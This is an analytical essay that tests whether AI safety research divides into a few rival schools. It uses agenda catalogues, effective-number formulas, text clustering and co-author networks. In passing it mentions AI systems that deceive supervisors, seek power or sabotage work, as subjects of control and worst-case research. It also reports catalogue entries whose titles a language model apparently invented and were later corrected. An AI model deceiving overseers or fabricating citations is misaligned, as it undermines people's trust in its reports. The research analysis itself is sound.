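Global workspace theory and integrated information theory make claims that rivals deny. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, set out predictions on which the two theories disagree. Leading supporters of each theory endorsed the predictions before laboratories with no stake in the result tested them. For example, workspace theorists expected the front of the brain to play an essential part in conscious perception, while integrated information theorists expected the important activity to be towards the back.

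The theories also have named opponents. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported results that challenged both theories. The study didn't find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and it found little sign of the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, says that debate over the theories continues and that critics have called integrated information theory a pseudoscience.

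Most of the literature is less argumentative. Del Pin and colleagues searched for publications from 2010 to 2020 that mentioned either of the two theories and found that less than 7% mentioned both. Some of those papers mentioned the second theory only in passing, so even this figure overstates the amount of debate. *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness* describes the field as divided into "insular camps" that look for evidence to confirm their own theories. The criterion of named opponents fits the leaders much better than the average paper. If the two groups had kept ignoring each other, Collins might have treated them as separate communities.

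It is harder to say whether someone can belong to only one school. Someone who thinks information becomes conscious by being broadcast can't also accept that integration alone is enough. But Del Pin and colleagues discuss the possibility that some theories are compatible because they explain different things, such as being awake and seeing a particular object. One person could support two such theories without contradiction, and the theories would then be complementary.

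Both theories have attracted new researchers. Bernard Baars published the original workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later turned it into a model of the brain. Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004, and Larissa Albantakis, who had joined his laboratory, was first author of its 2023 version. Workspace theory has lasted more than one of Collins's thirty-three-year generations but less than two, and integrated information theory has lasted less than one.

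The evidence is mixed on whether a school's claims survive a change of methods. Supporters of workspace theory kept its main claim as they moved from a psychological account to computer models and brain recordings. But in the collection of 412 experiments, methods alone were enough to predict which theory the authors would support, regardless of the results. Studies of workspace theory tended to use words and numbers, for example, while supporters of recurrent processing tended to use simple striped patterns. Some of the agreement within each group may come from its preference for one kind of experiment.

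On this evidence, the two theories are good candidates for schools, and workspace theory has the stronger case because it has lasted longer. The other leading theories would need the same examination, since appearing on several short lists doesn't show that a theory has opponents or students.

The long lists have survived alongside these candidates partly because proposing a theory is much easier than testing one. An author can add an entry to a catalogue with a single paper, while the contest between the two theories required several laboratories, the cooperation of both sides and years of work. A theory can also stay in a catalogue after people stop working on it. Seth and Bayne observed that theories were multiplying as data accumulated, when one might expect the data to rule some of them out. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how many theories have active groups behind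 them.

### Is the test too strict for team science?

Someone working on AI safety might object that the five criteria suit philosophers, who often write alone and identify strongly with a position. But researchers who work in teams and publish tools borrow from everyone. Their co-authors may disagree about the larger questions, and few technical papers name an opponent. The criteria might therefore miss real schools whose members' ordinary work looks cooperative.

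Rival schools can work together, as they have in consciousness science. Ferrante and colleagues' paper has forty-one authors, including Dehaene and Tononi, and the two sides cooperated on the experiment because they disagreed about what it would show. The collaboration has also released its recordings, described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so researchers can use the same data whichever theory they support.

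The objection is stronger for the criterion of named opponents. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on Frickel and Gross's article, quotes their view that successful movements usually rely on "mundane actions directed at contentious ends". Someone who thinks a rival approach is hopeless may quietly hire different people or fund different projects. So a lack of open criticism in papers is only weak evidence that there are no opponents. An observer should also look at essays, talks, reviews and funding decisions, where people have more reason to say what they think others are getting wrong.

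According to the same notes, Frickel and Gross think that movements arise more easily where researchers work individually, while working collectively helps an existing movement become established. If so, a field of large teams might produce fewer new schools but support existing ones more. This would not be a reason to relax the test.

Relaxing the test would also hide the useful distinction between tools and schools. A popular tool can influence a field more than any school does, and its makers lose nothing if it isn't counted as a school. If every tool with a team behind it counted as one, the number of schools would rise with each new release, even when nobody's views about the main problem had changed.

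Recording a separate answer for each criterion is better than giving only a pass or a fail. For a young group, the answer on teachers and recruits may have to be "too early to tell". In team science, an analyst also can't use co-authorship to assign people to schools, because that would put Dehaene and Tononi in the same one.

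## Counting by hand: the agenda catalogues

The compilers at Arb Research arrived at the figure of about seventy agendas by reading through a year's research and sorting it. Before counting, they had to decide where to look, what to keep and which work belonged together.

### How the compilers made the list

They collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. They also searched other people's reading lists, conference pages, a year of Twitter, and posts about AI on LessWrong, a related site. This gave them about 3,300 candidate links.

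A language model removed links that looked irrelevant and suggested where to file the rest. It missed things systematically, so the compilers reviewed and refiled the remaining links themselves. *Methodology* gives the number they kept as about 700 in one place and about 800 in another.

The compilers drafted a list of agendas early on, using the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the first papers they found. They divided the agendas among the team and spent about two hours on each entry. For sparse coding, which has 44 outputs (mostly papers and posts), that is less than three minutes per output. They asked ten friends to review a draft of about eighty pages, then asked fifty technical researchers to quickly check the parts closest to their expertise. They call the review shallow because of the time limit and because they "are not specialists in almost any of it".

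The result is a tree of broad headings that divide into agendas, but the same work can appear on several branches. For example, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally. The compilers put it under emergent misalignment, character training and model diffing (comparing models before and after fine-tuning), so adding up the outputs of all the agendas counts it three times.

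The compilers define an agenda loosely, by methods, aims or something sociological, so the term covers very different things. At one extreme they put the "very coherent" Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which traces how the parts of a model combine to produce an answer. At the other is "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on better and worse outputs. They call this work "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

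Both of these are spread over more than one entry in the list. Papers on circuits appear under both reverse engineering and sparse coding, and iterative alignment has separate entries for work during a model's initial training and work afterwards. So even where the compilers can point to a group with a clear identity, we can't count such groups by counting entries.

### Large and small entries

A tally of the list gives 74 agendas and 772 outputs, excluding the separate lists of outputs by company. Three of the 74 are catch-all categories: "Other interpretability", "Other evals" and "Other corrigibility". (Evals are evaluations, and a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) The other 71 vary widely in size.

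| Agenda | What its researchers do | Outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 57 | 100+ |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal numbers into recognisable components | 44 | 50–100 |
| Capability evals | Test what models can do | 34 | 100+ |
| Synthetic data | Use AI-generated examples to train better behaviour | 8 | 50–150 |
| Safeguards | Block attacks and harmful answers while a model is running | 6 | 100+ |
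| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and what it means to align them | 6 | 3 |
| Scientist AI | Build models that explain the world but don't pursue goals | 2 | 1–10 |

Twenty-five agendas, about a third of the list, have five outputs or fewer. Together they have 98 outputs, slightly fewer than the 101 for red-teaming and sparse coding.

The number of outputs is a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda. Three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda have as many outputs as the hundred or more who work on safeguards. The compilers estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense", but the two entries named after it have only eighteen outputs. Much of that work presumably goes into companies' products without appearing in a paper.

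The staff estimates are also rough. The range is 5 to 50 for control, which studies how to get useful work safely from models that may be trying to sabotage it. Eleven entries, including debate and agent foundations, have no estimate.

### The effective number of agendas

A plain count gives Scientist AI as much weight as red-teaming. The effective number corrects for this by giving larger groups more weight. If *n* is the number of outputs in each group, the formula is

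*N* = (sum of *n*)² / (sum of *n*²)

Dividing one by the sum of the squared shares gives the same answer. Political scientists use this measure to count the parties in a parliament so that a party with two seats counts for less than one with two hundred.

Suppose a field has four agendas with ten outputs each. The total is 40 and the squares add up to 400, so *N* is 1,600/400, or four. If one agenda has 37 outputs and the other three have one each, the total is still 40, but the squares add up to 1,372 and *N* falls to about 1.2, because in practice the field has one agenda and a few small projects.

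The next table has the figures needed to do this for the whole list, by agenda and by heading. For each heading, the fourth column is the sum of the squares of its agendas' output counts, and the last column is the square of its total. "White-box safety" is interpretability, and "Safety by construction" covers attempts to design systems with some assurance about what they will do. Agendas under "Multi-agent first" start from the interactions of several AI systems, people or institutions.

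| Heading | Agendas | Outputs | Squares of agendas' outputs, added up | Square of heading's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 2,776 | 49,284 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 4,578 | 40,804 |
| Evals | 12 | 183 | 5,489 | 33,489 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 523 | 4,225 |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | 666 | 3,844 |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 145 | 625 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 65 | 169 |
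| Total | 74 | 772 | 14,242 | 132,440 |

The square of 772 is 595,984. Dividing this by 14,242 gives an effective number of about 42 agendas, and dividing it by 132,440 gives about 4.5 headings.

The unequal sizes of the agendas account for only part of the gap between seventy and six. The field's output is as concentrated as if 42 agendas shared it equally, and 42 is still seven times Collins's upper limit.

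The figure of 42 depends heavily on how finely the compilers divided the largest subjects. If they had treated interpretability as one agenda instead of fourteen, *N* would be about 12. If they had also combined the twelve kinds of evaluation into one, *N* would be about 7.6, although the list would still have fifty entries. Merging small agendas changes *N* much less, because they contribute little to either sum.

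The effective number of agendas also depends on what the analyst uses to measure size. For the 63 agendas with staff estimates, it is about 34 if we take the middle of each range and count "100+" as 100. Iterative alignment has no leader, and the compilers only doubtfully regard it as a unit, but adding it as a single group of 500 people halves the effective number to about 17. This second figure is very approximate because some of those people probably work on other agendas too.

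### Why 4.5 doesn't confirm Collins's law

An effective number of 4.5 is within Collins's range of three to six, but the formula can't show that the agendas contain four or five schools. With seven headings, *N* has to be between one and seven. It reaches seven only if all the headings are equal, and it falls below three only if a few of them are very dominant. Most ordinary lists with seven headings will therefore give a result in Collins's range, whatever their subject.

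Randomly reassigning the 74 agendas to seven headings of the same sizes (25, 14, 12, 9, 6, 5 and 3) would make the headings meaningless, but the effective number would still average a little under five. The real figure of 4.5 is close to this, so it is almost no evidence of how the work under each heading fits together.

Small editorial changes can also move the figure out of the range. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, had four main headings, one of which covered both evaluations and interpretability. Combining those two headings in the 2025 list reduces *N* to about 2.9. The 2025 list also has two groups within black-box safety, "Model psychology" and "Better data". If these two groups and red-teaming each became a main heading, *N* would rise to about 6.5.

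The headings don't satisfy the criteria for schools either. Researchers can work on black-box methods without rejecting anything that interpretability researchers believe. The compilers put unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, under black-box safety, though they describe it as a mixture of black-box and white-box approaches. Debate has its own entry under "Make AI solve it", but at least five papers on debate appear under black-box safety, in an entry called "Black-box make-AI-solve-it". Jacob Steinhardt appears under three of the seven headings.

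Collins's count also gives a small school with devoted students the same weight as a large one. The effective number measures how concentrated a field's output was in a given year, so it could stay at 4.5 for a century even if none of the field's positions lasted longer than a decade.

### A second classification with seven groups

Another catalogue has a similar number of groups, seven. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The model read each title and abstract, picked out the papers on AI safety, and then assigned each of the 2,182 that passed a second check to one main subdomain. The researchers drew up the nineteen subdomains, in seven groups, by hand from published safety agendas, and the model only sorted papers into them.

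The seven groups in *Whose Safety?* give an effective number of about 4.1, close to the 4.5 for the Arb Research headings. This similarity is not good evidence that the groups are real, because the two catalogues divide the field quite differently. *Whose Safety?* has no group for black-box methods, and it puts red-teaming with defences against attacks, whereas the Arb Research catalogue puts it with evaluations. The figures are similar mainly because both catalogues have seven groups, a few of which are much larger than the rest.

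The two catalogues differ much more at the next level down. The nineteen subdomains in *Whose Safety?* have an effective number of about 4.9, compared with 42 for the other catalogue's 74 agendas. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the papers, so dividing the rest more finely barely changes the effective number. *Whose Safety?* puts its 761 interpretability papers in one subdomain, whereas the other catalogue divides interpretability, a quarter of its outputs, among fourteen agendas.

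The counts also depend on which kinds of publication are included. Arb Research found 22 outputs on control in one year, while the catalogue of conference papers included only two in six years. Some papers on control may have been placed in a neighbouring subdomain, such as monitoring. But a catalogue of conference papers also leaves out essays and unreviewed reports, where researchers on a new agenda may do much of their early work. The longer list is therefore better for finding small groups that could become schools.

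### Sorting the same agendas by other questions

The compilers also sorted their agendas in two ways that are separate from the seven headings. In one, they guessed for most entries how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to be useful, and called this the "target case". Twenty-five agendas target the average case, nineteen a pessimistic case and eighteen the worst case, in which AI systems may seek power and deceive their developers from the start. Twelve have no clear classification.

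This gives three groups of fairly similar size, a number also within Collins's range. The target case is more useful for finding camps than a heading such as "Evals", because people can disagree about how hard alignment will be. But the compilers assigned the labels to agendas, not to people, and a researcher who thinks the worst case is unlikely may still prepare for it.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the agendas by the problems they might help solve, using a list that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023. Twenty-four agendas address the problem that human values are hard to specify precisely, while only six address the problem that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off or modified.

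These groups overlap. Sparse coding, for example, might help with three of the problems. An analyst can't put such figures directly into the formula for *N*, which assumes that each output belongs to one group. The overlap is also a reason not to treat the problems as rival positions, since the same work can contribute to several of them.

### What the catalogue misses

The compilers used only public information, mostly papers and blog posts. They tried to include early work that is hard to explain to outsiders, but they say they generally failed and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. The list is therefore probably too short, because a few people with an unusual idea may spend years talking and exchanging private documents before they publish anything. This omission matters for Collins's theory, which gives a large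 role to conversations and personal contact.

The list leaves out policy, strategy, misuse and most work on restraining AI capabilities. A group that mainly wanted to slow down AI development would therefore hardly appear, even if it had a strong diagnosis, well-known opponents and many recruits. These limits aren't completely consistent, because the list includes tests of whether models know how to make weapons, and defences against users who try to get round a model's restrictions, both of which have a lot to do with misuse.

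Some details were wrong when the review first came out. AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out in a comment that the titles of all three outputs listed for it were invented, though the links led to real AE Studio work with different titles. The entry also included a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The company suggested that a language model had made up the titles and that nobody had noticed during the review.

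The compilers said that they had written the review themselves and had used language models only for specific tasks, including extracting details about each paper. They corrected the entry for *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, which now has real titles, beginning with a paper on making AI agents more honest by reducing the difference between how they represent themselves and others. The entry still has three outputs, so the mistake did not affect the tally, but it would have misled anyone who used the titles to decide what kind of agenda this was or which camp it belonged to.

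Among the smaller errors, the red-teaming entry lists two works twice. Removing the duplicates brings its total to 55 and leaves the effective number for the whole catalogue at about 42. Two entries include the same paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better later), but one gives the first author as Nevan Wichers and the other as Said Boulite. Anyone using these lists to link co-authors would connect the wrong people. Such errors hardly affect the count, but they are a good reason to check individual entries before drawing conclusions from them.

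### Catalogues with a few broad headings

Official catalogues tend to have far fewer categories. In April 2025, more than a hundred researchers and officials from eleven countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. A committee had drafted a document from existing research plans, and it revised the draft in response to the participants' comments. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), has three main areas:

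- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe the harms from a system could be.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification.
- Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

These areas follow the life of an AI system, so they resemble the departments of an engineering firm. They also overlap, according to the document, which gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter can belong to different areas depending on whether it counts as part of the system.

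*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has four areas. One is societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures that nobody manages to prevent. It was a subsection of control in 2025, but after a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, the contributors decided that prevention was not enough and gave resilience its own area.

Both editions have thirteen subsections, though not the same thirteen. The 2025 edition groups them into three areas of seven, three and three, and the 2026 edition into four areas of five, three, two and three. If we treat the subsections as equal in size, the effective number of areas rises from about 2.5 to 3.6. This increase crosses Collins's lower limit, but it came from a new judgement about priorities and is not evidence that another school had appeared.

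The Singapore areas fit the idea that safety research is a division of labour, but the document would probably look the same even if its contributors disagreed strongly about other things. Its organisers wanted points of broad agreement that could guide funding and international cooperation. People who disagree about whether present methods can ever make highly capable systems safe can still agree that someone should test those systems.

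The two catalogues also define the field differently. Neither covers policy research, and only Arb Research excludes resilience, which is now one of the four areas in the Singapore document. Merging entries alone therefore can't turn one list into the other, and some of the difference between four and seventy comes from the lists covering different work.

A third way to divide the field is by research area, as *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* does, rather than by the kind of threat or the stage in a model's life. The taxonomy doesn't separate theory from experiments, whereas "Theory" is one of the seven headings discussed above. Its author warns that a topic with more detail isn't necessarily more important, since the amount of detail is "mostly a signal of my familiarity with the topic". The same is probably true of other hand-made lists, because specialists see distinctions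 within their own subject that they would miss in somebody else's, and can easily turn them into separate entries.

A larger team with more time could reduce this bias, but according to *Methodology*, the field is growing by about 20% a year, which would double the number of links in around four years. The compilers expect that making such a detailed list by hand will eventually become impractical, even with help from language models.

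## Counting by machine: text clusters and co-author networks

According to *Methodology*, the Arb Research compilers asked an AI to revise their list of agendas to fit the papers they had collected. They also tried automated clustering, in which a program groups similar texts without preset headings. They thought neither result was very good.

They don't explain what went wrong, but a program that compares texts can detect an agenda's shared methods, aims or collaborators only if these affect the wording. Other researchers have published machine-made maps of AI safety and neighbouring fields, with two to ten groups each.

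### How text becomes clusters

A language model first converts each document, usually just its title and abstract, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Documents on similar topics get similar lists. We can treat each list as a point in space and measure how far apart two documents are.

The analyst then picks a number of clusters, *k*, and runs an algorithm, usually k-means. The algorithm places *k* centres among the points and assigns every document to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its documents, and repeats the assigning and moving until nothing changes. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) points out that this always produces exactly *k* clusters, even if the data contain no groups.

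To choose *k*, analysts often look at the residuals, the distances between the documents and the centres of their clusters. They square these distances and add them up:

*SSE* = sum of (distance from each document to its nearest centre)²

The total shrinks as centres are added and reaches zero when every document has its own cluster, so analysts can't just pick the *k* with the smallest total. Instead, they usually plot the total against *k* and look for an "elbow", the point after which extra clusters reduce the total only slightly.

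An invented example shows the weakness of this method. Suppose six documents lie along a line. In collection A they are at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, which makes two obvious groups. In collection B they are at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no groups. The table gives the smallest possible total for each *k*.

| *k* | Collection A (two groups) | Collection B (no groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
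| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The curve for A bends sharply at two, as it should. But the curve for B also falls steeply and then levels off, so an analyst could easily see an elbow at two or three.

Schubert found the same problem in larger artificial data sets. Various published rules for finding the elbow gave answers between four and six clusters for evenly scattered points that had no clusters. These answers are all within Collins's range of three to six schools, so an elbow count in that range is poor evidence for his law.

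Better methods compare the residuals with those expected from data without clusters, and some can give one group as the answer. But more than one number of clusters may still be reasonable. Schubert generated a data set with 25 clusters, some of which overlapped. The paper's new measure showed its largest improvement at eight clusters and its last at 25, while several other measures gave 21. Schubert thinks both eight and 25 could be useful, depending on the purpose. Abbott's repeated divisions cause the same difficulty, because a field can have real groups at more than one level.

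Some algorithms don't need *k* in advance. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, uses one called HDBSCAN, which finds regions where documents are densely packed. The researchers wanted the number of clusters to come from the data rather than from the five domains they had drawn up by hand. But the analyst still has to decide how many documents a region needs to count as a cluster.

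### Five clusters in 2022

The first large study of this kind in AI safety, *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), is now mainly of historical interest. It analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, using SPECTER, an embedding model that turns each document into a list of 768 numbers, and k-means, set to produce five clusters.

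| Cluster | Subject | Authors with the most articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment and usually learn by trial and error | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34) |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17) |
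| AI governance | How humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19) |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and stopping systems from acting against it | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32) |

The algorithm sorted the articles into five unnamed clusters, which Kirchner and colleagues then named, partly by looking at who had written the most in each. They chose the number of clusters from a curve of residuals and acknowledged that the choice "has a subjective component". They also warned that articles with similar text don't necessarily share a method or a research agenda.

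The author lists support that warning. Armstrong is among the five most frequent authors in four of the five clusters, and Paul Christiano in two. If these clusters were rival schools, both men would belong to more than one.

Some differences between clusters may come from writing style. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on the preprint server. The model's input for papers was the abstract, but many posts have no abstract, so their opening paragraphs were used instead. An informal essay and a technical paper could therefore be placed far apart even if their authors agreed.

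Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether their map was stable. They trained a program to find relevant preprints they had missed, added these to the collection and drew the map again. The original clusters still occupied separate regions. This is good evidence that the articles in each cluster have something in common, but it doesn't favour five clusters over four or eight, because they didn't choose *k* again for the larger collection.

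We also can't determine the size of each cluster from the published figures. The five sizes add up to 3,201, but the collection had only 2,845 articles, so any effective number calculated from them would be unreliable.

The map is also out of date. The researchers collected the posts in March 2022, when a language model was the standard example of a tool. Language models now often act as agents, which makes the line between the first and third clusters much less clear.

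### A different collection gives a different map

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found four clusters, and only one of them closely resembles any of those five. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following up eleven influential works, and after screening they had 383. A program then linked terms that occurred in the same title or abstract and sorted the terms into groups:

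- people and society, including trust, accountability and assurance that a system is safe
- safe reinforcement learning, which means training systems by trial and error without letting them do dangerous things
- supervised learning, mostly the problem of classifying data correctly when some of it is noisy or unusual
- attacks that try to fool a model, and defences against them

The reinforcement learning group is similar to the agent alignment cluster of 2022. Alignment foundations has no counterpart. This isn't surprising, because most of that work appeared on the Alignment Forum, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out forums and most preprints. They say a comprehensive analysis would need to include both.

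The search terms also matter. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), a paper on using language models to describe clusters, points out that every later stage of such an analysis depends on the papers the search retrieves. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data and attacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose terms that engineers use, so their map offers limited support for their argument that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering.

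Their clusters also contain words, while the 2022 clusters contain articles. One paper can use terms from all four groups, so we can't treat the groups as four kinds of paper, let alone four kinds of researcher.

### Clustering opinions instead of topics

A topic is something people can share while disagreeing about everything that matters. One way round this is to cluster people by their opinions. A software entrepreneur on a fellowship tried it with Twitter, starting from about fifty hand-picked accounts and using data on who followed whom to find other influential people who discussed AI. The project collected about 400,000 tweets from some 740 accounts. A language model summarised each person's views, and the summaries fell into five main groups:

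- the "pragmatic safety establishment", who think good institutions and technical safeguards can make advanced AI safe
- the "high P(doom)ers", who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium
- people who want to build more capable systems as fast as possible and solve safety problems along the way
- supporters of open-source AI, who mainly fear the concentration of power in a few companies
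- sceptics who doubt that present methods will lead to general intelligence and want more attention to existing harms

These groups look much more like camps than the text clusters do, because each has a diagnosis that at least one of the others rejects. But the project covered people who talk about AI in general, and only the first two groups clearly belong to AI safety. The first is also very broad, and its members could disagree about which safeguards will work.

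The method has weak points too. The starting accounts influenced who was included, and a language model compressed up to a thousand tweets, including any jokes and changes of mind, into one position. The total of five matches both the 2022 study and *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, which is based on its author's judgement, but the three lists divide different populations in different ways.

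### Safety and ethics

The best-known division in research on the harms of AI is between safety and ethics. Safety researchers try to make systems reliable and controllable, often to prevent future catastrophes. Ethics researchers concentrate on fairness, accountability and the harm that existing systems do, especially to people who are already disadvantaged.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two arguments between the two fields. Critics of safety research say it diverts money, talent and attention from present injustices to speculative risks. Critics of ethics research say demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on.

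To measure the divide between safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, selected papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed if it had keywords from both. They then scored each author based on all of that author's papers.

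The researchers then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

Roytburg and Miller decided in advance that there were two groups, then measured how separate they were. Their study doesn't count camps, because it couldn't discover a third group or find out whether either one was divided. An appendix maps papers by similarity and sorts them into ten k-means clusters. The ten clusters don't contradict the two groups, because the researchers chose both numbers.

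Whether a homophily of 83.1% is high depends on the number of groups. If links formed without regard to group, about half would join members of the same group in a field with two groups of similar size, compared with a tenth in a field with ten equal groups. The 83.1% is therefore high for two groups, but we can't compare it directly with a figure for a field divided into ten.

A more serious problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. If two people write a paper together, both get its keywords. An author who works only on safety can therefore never be linked to one who works only on ethics, so any link between the two sides must involve at least one author with mixed work. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% have mixed work, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned these authors to a side.

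Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and homophily was significantly higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. But shuffling authors' labels also removes the similarity that the method creates between co-authors. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's score. The divide would probably remain, but it might look smaller.

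The keywords also cause errors. In a test on hand-labelled papers, they wrongly accepted 41.3% of the negative examples for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed many such papers from the collection, but the keywords still determined the labels of those that remained. For example, "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, and a paper that mentions "AI transparency" matches both lists.

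### Are a few people holding the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results behind this claim are about authors rather than papers. They found that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected 5% of authors.

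With shuffled labels, the figure is still 86.4%, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety or ethics. In any network where a few people have very many co-authors, most of the short routes between other people go through them.

The data on shorter and longer chains also suggest a more modest divide than the researchers' word "schism" implies. Within five steps, chains connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so safety–ethics pairs are slightly more likely to be connected than pairs of ethics researchers. Within seven steps, cross-group pairs no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for pairs within a group.

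Even a perfect measure of co-authorship would be weak evidence of camps. Working in different departments or going to different conferences can keep people from writing together, and opponents sometimes do write together, as Dehaene and Tononi did in consciousness science.

### How often do the two fields argue?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closer to measuring disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, half from two ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints. They used a language model to score the full text of each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

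They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 were in "radical confrontation", meaning they tried to discredit the other side. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Much of it was about how capable AI could become. One ethics paper objected that fears of losing control assume a level of competence that existing systems often lack.

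The large figure for disengagement is hard to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper also gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone writing about noisy data may have no reason to mention it. The result is equally compatible with two hostile groups ignoring each other and with a peaceful division of labour.

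The researchers also had a language model examine the 163 more engaged papers and record each one's position on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, 70.89% were endorsements and only 1.36%, or about seventeen, were outright rejections. Another 26.32% were qualified, such as accepting that a safeguard works but only under certain conditions. Searching only for outright rejections will therefore miss most of the disagreement in such papers.

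These classifications are uncertain. The researchers' own scores for engagement at first agreed with the model's at 0.48, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements, so the higher figure isn't a fully independent check.

Like Roytburg and Miller, they defined the two groups in advance. They also made cluster maps of the text but judged them too coarse for detailed analysis. Their embeddings suggest that the two fields' papers have become more similar, although they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

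### A design that could find camps

Papers that use similar vocabulary can still disagree. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment" by analysing arguments, without clustering. An aligned system may be one that reliably does the task its developers intended, one that doesn't make society worse, or one that won't try to take control from humans.

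These aims can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will want language models to make fewer factual errors, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object, because more accurate models are more capable and could be better at deceiving the people who supervise them. Papers on the two sides would share many words, so a text-clustering program could easily put them in the same cluster.

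Ordinary citation networks have a similar defect. *Organization of networks with tagged nodes and biased links* (2010) counts 119 citation links between supporters of intelligent design and defenders of evolution. People have to cite their opponents to attack them, so a program that treats every citation as a sign of closeness will group such opponents together.

A better design would record why one author cites another. The analyst would collect papers, essays and forum posts, label each citation as supporting, disputing or neutral, and record the claim it concerns. A program would then look for groups whose members mostly support each other and mostly dispute the claims of other groups. The method would have to allow for finding only one group or no clear groups, and the analyst would compare the result with networks in which the supporting and disputing labels had been shuffled.

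In the invented field of ten researchers described earlier, Carla and Dev worked on the same agenda but disagreed about whether current methods would be enough. Text clustering and co-authorship would put them in the same group, but a citation in which Dev disputed Carla's main claim would separate them.

Researchers already have methods for finding such citations. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, searched the text of more than four million articles for words such as "contrary", "controversy" and "refute" near words such as "studies" or "results". They distinguish papers that contradict another paper from papers that only report a controversy among others, but they count both kinds together. Someone looking for camps would have to separate them, because the first kind is more useful for that purpose, as it shows which side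 the author is on.

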